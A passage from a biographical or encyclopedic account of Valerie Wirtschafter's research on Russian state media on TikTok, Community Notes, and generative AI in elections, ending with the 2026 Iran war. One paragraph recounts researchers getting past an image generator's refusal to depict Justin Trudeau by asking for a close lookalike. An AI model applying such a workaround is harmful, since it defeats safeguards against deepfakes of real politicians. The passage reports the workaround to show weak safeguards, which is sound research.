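These are averages per post, and Russian accounts posted far more on the other two platforms. Wirtschafter's figures imply that about 12,000 of the more than 300,000 posts on all three platforms in early 2024 were on TikTok. TikTok was therefore an efficient outlet for Russian state media, but it didn't necessarily give them their largest total audience.

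Only 5% of the posts on TikTok, 4% on X and 1% on Telegram mentioned US politics. Her search terms included "nato" and "united states", so some of these posts were about the war in Ukraine. Other common subjects were Biden's age and the commentator Tucker Carlson's interview with Vladimir Putin. Spanish-language accounts posted 22 of the 30 most popular TikTok posts on US politics. Such posts can reach Spanish speakers in the United States, Latin America and Spain, but the engagement totals do not show where the viewers lived.

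AP noted that TikTok tightened its rules a few weeks after the Brookings study. In *Strengthening our approach to countering influence attempts* (2024), dated May 23, TikTok announced restrictions on state-affiliated accounts that tried to reach foreign audiences on current affairs. It would stop recommending their videos in users' For You feeds and bar the accounts from advertising abroad. Brookings claims that Wirtschafter's work has influenced technology companies, and this policy is the clearest candidate, but the only evidence is the timing, and TikTok's announcement does not mention her research.

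In September 2024 TikTok went further and removed accounts linked to the parent organisations of RT and Sputnik (Hadero 2024, *TikTok removes Russian state media accounts for 'covert influence operations'*). It had already labelled the accounts, kept them out of the For You feed and restricted their videos in the EU and the UK, according to Engadget's *TikTok removes Russian state-owned media accounts for 'covert influence'*. TikTok gave covert activity as its reason for the ban, whereas Wirtschafter had measured what the accounts posted openly.

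### Exposure and persuasion

None of these studies measured whether anyone changed their mind. The podcast counts cover what hosts made available, and the search study recorded which pages people would have been shown, whether or not they clicked. The TikTok figures are closer to a measure of audience, but people can watch a video without believing it, or comment on it to disagree.

Wirtschafter had no reliable listening figures for most podcasts, so she counted the hosts' Facebook and Twitter followers instead. The hosts of the ten shows with the highest rates of false claims had more than 28 million followers combined. This total counts some people more than once, and many followers may never listen to the shows.

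Wirtschafter looked for signs that listeners noticed false claims. Shows with a higher share of episodes containing such claims tended to have more negative written reviews on Apple Podcasts, but their star ratings showed no clear pattern. She cautioned that other differences between the shows could explain the result.

Wirtschafter told AFP that something in the relationship between a podcast's host and audience lends the host credibility and trust. That might help podcasts persuade people. In 2021 she pointed to a strong correlation between listening to Rogan and reluctance to be vaccinated. Rogan may have made listeners more hesitant, but people also choose shows that match their views, so hesitant people may have preferred his.

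She cited research that found exposure to Russian propaganda on Twitter during the 2016 US election was concentrated among relatively few users and did not meaningfully change voters' beliefs. She argued that such propaganda might still affect behaviour, for example by making people who already agree with it more willing to act, and she was studying this with co-authors in 2024. Testing it requires comparing similar people who did and did not see the material, and she urged TikTok to give researchers the data they would need.

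## Community Notes data and her views on AI in elections

Researchers who study social media often lack data from the platforms, but X publishes all the Community Notes that users write and the ratings other users give them. Wirtschafter has used these records to examine how well volunteers can moderate a platform and to estimate how much disputed content involves generative AI.

### How a note becomes public

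Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 as a US pilot called Birdwatch, according to *Beyond Community Notes* (2025). It made notes visible to all US users in October 2022 and to users worldwide that December. New contributors can only rate other people's notes. They earn the right to write their own by giving ratings that help settle whether a note is helpful.

A note appears below a post only if enough contributors with "different perspectives" find it helpful. X infers these perspectives from past ratings, so two people who have often disagreed about notes count as different. Under simple majority rule, the larger or more active political side could attach notes to its opponents' posts and vote down notes on its own. Research on the pilot had found that partisanship strongly influenced how people wrote and rated notes.

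In its basic form, the algorithm predicts each rating with a short formula:

rating ≈ μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the average rating, i(rater) is how generous the rater usually is, and i(note) is how helpful the note is to people in general. The two f values place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm learns from the ratings. If only people at one end of the scale like a note, the product of the f values explains most of its support and i(note) stays low. If people at both ends like it, shared viewpoint cannot explain the support, and i(note) rises. The note becomes public when i(note) is high enough.

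The rule has a cost. An accurate note on a divisive subject can remain hidden because one camp will not endorse it.

### The 2023 study

Wirtschafter and Sharanya Majumder, a project assistant at Brookings, published *Future Challenges for Online, Crowdsourced Content Moderation* in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* in September 2023. The commentary assessed Community Notes before and after the program's expansion. Its data ran from the start of the pilot to February 24, 2023, and covered 52,000 notes and 1.3 million ratings from 27,000 contributors.

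Only about 3,400 notes (7%) ended up with the status "helpful", which makes a note public. The share rose from 4% before the expansion to about 12% afterwards. Nearly 7,000 people had written notes, but about 80% had never written a helpful one, and only five had written 50 or more.

The expansion also made the program more politically balanced. Wirtschafter and Majumder used the accounts that users followed to estimate the politics of those whose tweets received notes. Before the expansion, liberal users received about 50% of the notes and conservative users 24%. Afterwards the gap shrank to about 12 percentage points. It was 8 points without tweets about Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, a frequent subject of the liberal users' tweets that received notes.

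The authors found little sign that a public note changed its target's behaviour. Their counts imply that about 70% of tweets with public notes had disappeared by mid-March 2023, compared with 71% of tweets whose notes stayed hidden. They could not tell whether users had deleted the tweets or Twitter had removed them, and tweets with public notes may have differed in other ways from those with hidden notes. Because so many tweets had disappeared, the political comparison is also limited, as it covers only users whose tweets were still online.

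Users who received a public note did not get less engagement on their later tweets, and they gained a median of about 500 followers in the week the note appeared. They probably gained followers because a viral tweet attracts both followers and notes, but the authors said they could not tell what part the note played. Chuai and colleagues later reported a more favourable result in a 2024 paper, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*.

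Wirtschafter and Majumder raised concerns about speed throughout the study but did not measure how long notes took to appear. They argued that the program had to grow quickly to keep up with new content and that contributors were wasting effort on old posts. One note, for example, corrected a 2015 tweet from Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder had since been convicted of fraud.

Their proposals followed from these problems:

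- Limit how long after a post appears users can write notes about it.
- Enrol qualified users automatically and let them opt out.
- Experiment with a lower requirement for agreement, while guarding against partisan targeting.
- Let some trusted "super users" overrule the crowd in particularly bad cases, as Wikipedia's administrators can.

The last two proposals would help most with elections, where the authors expected agreement to be hardest to reach, but they would also weaken the protection the agreement rule provides. A super user can decide faster than a group can reach consensus, but people who distrust professional fact-checkers may distrust the super user for the same reasons.

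### The model spreads to Meta

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its independent fact-checkers with notes written by users, starting in the United States, according to the Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025). Wirtschafter said the change was "likely to make the information environment worse", as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meta Ends Fact-Checking, Raising Risks of Disinformation to Democracy*. In 2025, X piloted a version of this model in which AI programs could write notes and human contributors still rated them.

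AI note writers could help with a shortage of volunteers. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that people write more notes after X publishes one of theirs. But only about 10% of notes were reaching the public, and the share was falling, so most writers never got that encouragement. Wirtschafter and Majumder had found much the same two years earlier.

### Her argument about AI and the 2024 elections

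The 2023 study also led Wirtschafter to consider generative AI. Almost one in five of the surviving tweets with public notes contained a doctored or misleading image, video or quotation. She and Majumder warned that AI would make such material cheaper to produce and harder for volunteers to recognise.

In *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*, published by Brookings in January 2024, Wirtschafter argued that generative AI had not produced the flood of falsehoods many commentators had predicted after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. She thought this was because people who wanted to mislead others could already use old or miscaptioned images. She still thought a few fakes could do serious damage at the right moment.

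Her main example was Slovakia. Two days before the September 2023 parliamentary election, an audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-NATO party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Fact-checkers quickly pointed out odd phrasing and sounds, but Slovakia's media and politicians must avoid election announcements in the 48 hours before a vote, which limited the spread of corrections. Meta's policy on manipulated media also covered video but not audio. The case shows how timing and gaps in the rules can help a fake spread. It doesn't show that the clip changed the result, and the Brookings report doesn't estimate its effect on votes.

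Convincing fakes create another danger, because a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake. Researchers call the advantage that politicians gain from this doubt the "liar's dividend". During Argentina's 2023 presidential election, recordings appeared in which Carlos Melconian, candidate Patricia Bullrich's choice for economy minister, seemed to offer government jobs in exchange for sexual favours. Bullrich suggested that the recordings were AI-generated. Melconian did not explicitly deny in later interviews that they were real, and nobody had established whether they were when Wirtschafter wrote about the case. She cited a survey experiment in which voters became more likely to support a politician who called a true scandal misinformation.

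She concluded that generative AI might do the most harm by letting people falsely dismiss real material as AI-generated. If so, counting AI fakes will miss much of that harm, and exaggerated warnings about fakes could add to it by making these false denials more believable.

### What the 1% figure measured

Wirtschafter's best-known evidence that there were few AI fakes came from Community Notes. She searched notes downloaded on January 24, 2024, for terms such as "deepfake", "Midjourney", "artificial intelligence" and its Spanish equivalent. Slightly more than 1% of the more than 300,000 notes from the previous year contained such a term. This is a share of all the notes that users wrote, including those that never became public, and several notes can concern the same post, so it doesn't measure the share of misleading posts that contained AI-generated media, let alone the share of all posts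 on X.

The method could miss AI content because contributors see only some misleading posts, may not recognise a good fake, and may call a post "fake" without mentioning AI. Wirtschafter said the figure was probably an undercount because contributors had limited capacity. She also left out notes in non-Latin alphabets, though these were only 2.2% of the total. The method could overcount too, since a note may mention ChatGPT because the post is about ChatGPT.

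As a second test, she searched about 1,300 claims that PolitiFact had rated false since ChatGPT's release, and about 6% of the fact-checks mentioned AI generation. PolitiFact chooses which claims to examine, so the higher share may partly reflect its interest in a new kind of fake. Both measures were rough, but neither suggested that AI content had overwhelmed other falsehoods by early 2024.

### Remedies

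The Brookings report proposed measures against fakes at three stages. When a tool creates an image, it can add a watermark or attach a record of the image's origin and later edits. Wirtschafter wanted companies to adopt both quickly, although a screenshot can remove the record and makers of other AI models may not take part. She also suggested that AI companies require extra verification from anyone who wants to generate images of a candidate.

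To limit the spread of fakes, she urged platforms to extend their rules to all media and to share a database of harmful election fakes, modeled on the hash-sharing database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. For detection, she recommended better tools, public education and legally guaranteed data access for researchers. She also gave advice on spotting errors such as extra fingers, but expected it to become less useful as AI models improved.

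In a June 2024 Brookings podcast interview, *What role is AI playing in election disinformation?*, Wirtschafter still saw limited evidence that people were widely using AI tools to mislead US voters. She was more worried about local elections and countries without a free press. Journalists had quickly exposed an AI-generated robocall that imitated President Joe Biden and urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, but a similar call in a small town might go unnoticed.

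She also gave an example of how weak the companies' safeguards were. She and her colleagues asked an image generator for a picture of Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, and it refused, but when they asked for someone who looked much like the Canadian leader, it produced what was basically a picture of him.

Wirtschafter praised Taiwan for preparing its voters with fact-checkers and national awareness campaigns, and Brazil's electoral court for banning deepfakes around elections. She acknowledged that Brazil's speech laws are very different from those of the United States. Her priorities for the months before the US election were to tell people where to check voting information, train election officials in basic cybersecurity, and raise awareness without a "sense of doom".

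She did not treat every political use of AI as harmful. In Belarus, where real opposition candidates were banned, an AI-generated candidate could criticise the government without risk of imprisonment. She also noted in her January report that AI translation could help campaigns reach voters in their own languages.

Beyond elections, she published a piece in January 2024 on AI and nonstate armed groups, such as insurgents and criminal organisations. A year later she contributed to a Carnegie Endowment paper on how to measure generative AI's effects. Her own figures on AI, like her podcast and TikTok counts, do not measure such effects.

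### Later evidence

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 91,452 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, all with a Community Note that raters had found helpful. Based on the notes, an AI model classified 4,577 of the posts, about 5%, as AI-generated.

This is several times Wirtschafter's figure, but the two do not conflict. Drolsbach and Pröllochs counted posts with public notes, whereas she counted all notes, and their data covered another year. People who disagree about politics may also agree more easily that an image is fake than that a political claim is misleading, which would raise the AI share among public notes. The classification was also uncertain. Three research assistants who checked 400 posts judged 75% of the posts classified as AI and 22% of the others to be AI-generated, and their agreement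 with one another was only fair.

The study also supports her view that a small number of fakes can matter. After adjusting for account size, media type and other factors, the researchers found that AI-generated posts received about 11% more reposts and 34% more likes than other misleading posts. Many of the AI posts were light-hearted, and in a subsample 30% were about entertainment, compared with 17% of the others. An AI model rated the AI posts slightly less believable and less harmful than the others. According to the abstract, AI fakes come from smaller accounts, but in the results the accounts that posted them had more followers on average.

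An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argued that fears about AI and elections had been overblown. Wirtschafter similarly wrote in Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* (April 2026) that AI content had been present in 2024 but had not derailed elections around the world.

AI-related terms appeared in 1.5% of Community Notes at the time of the 2024 US election and in 7% to 8% in early 2026. The increase began before the US and Israeli attack on Iran on February 28, 2026. Wirtschafter linked part of it to false content about the Bondi Beach terrorist attack in Australia and violence connected with immigration enforcement in Minnesota. After the war began, users wrote more than 5,000 notes that mentioned AI-generated content.

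| Source | What it counted | Period | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | All notes on X | Year to January 2024 | Just over 1% |
| Brookings | Claims PolitiFact rated false | November 2022 to January 2024 | 6% |
| Drolsbach and Pröllochs | Posts with public notes | January 2023 to January 2025 | 5% |
| Brookings | All notes on X | 2024 US election | 1.5% |
| Brookings | All notes on X | Early 2026 | 7–8% |

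The first and last rows are not strictly comparable, because Wirtschafter changed her search terms. The 2026 list dropped the Spanish terms and added "bot", "bard" and "palm", which can appear in notes unrelated to AI-generated media. The rise since the 2024 election is too large to dismiss, but some of it may have occurred because people have become quicker to suspect AI. The 1% figure is best treated as an estimate for 2023, and her prediction in the same report that AI content would become more common was correct.

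### Crowd moderation in wartime

Wirtschafter's Iran article combined her work on Community Notes and AI. A company can reassign its own moderators to a crisis, she argued, but it cannot control which volunteers turn up. Volunteers may also lack the tools or skill to identify AI content. The share of notes that became public had fallen, while the share mentioning AI had grown. She still thought community moderation could build trust, but objected to relying on it when demand for information surged.

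She also saw signs of the liar's dividend. Some open-source investigators, who verify events from public images and data, had used supposed AI detection tools to reject authentic pictures. X's chatbot, Grok, had labelled videos of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu as deepfakes, which fuelled rumours about his whereabouts. A note that mentions AI may therefore wrongly call a real image fake, so her count includes some authentic material. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the same problem during the war, when people dismissed documentation of war crimes as fabricated before examining it.

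Wirtschafter argued that AI had become an extension of Iran's war effort. Iran was militarily weaker than its opponents, and she thought it was using fabricated scenes of successful strikes to exaggerate its strength and reduce American support for the war. She called for better detection, ways to authenticate real images, and moderation that could flag uncertain material during a crisis.

In September 2026 she and 18 co-authors published *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (Klein, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings collection on the risks of AI and how regulation might address them.
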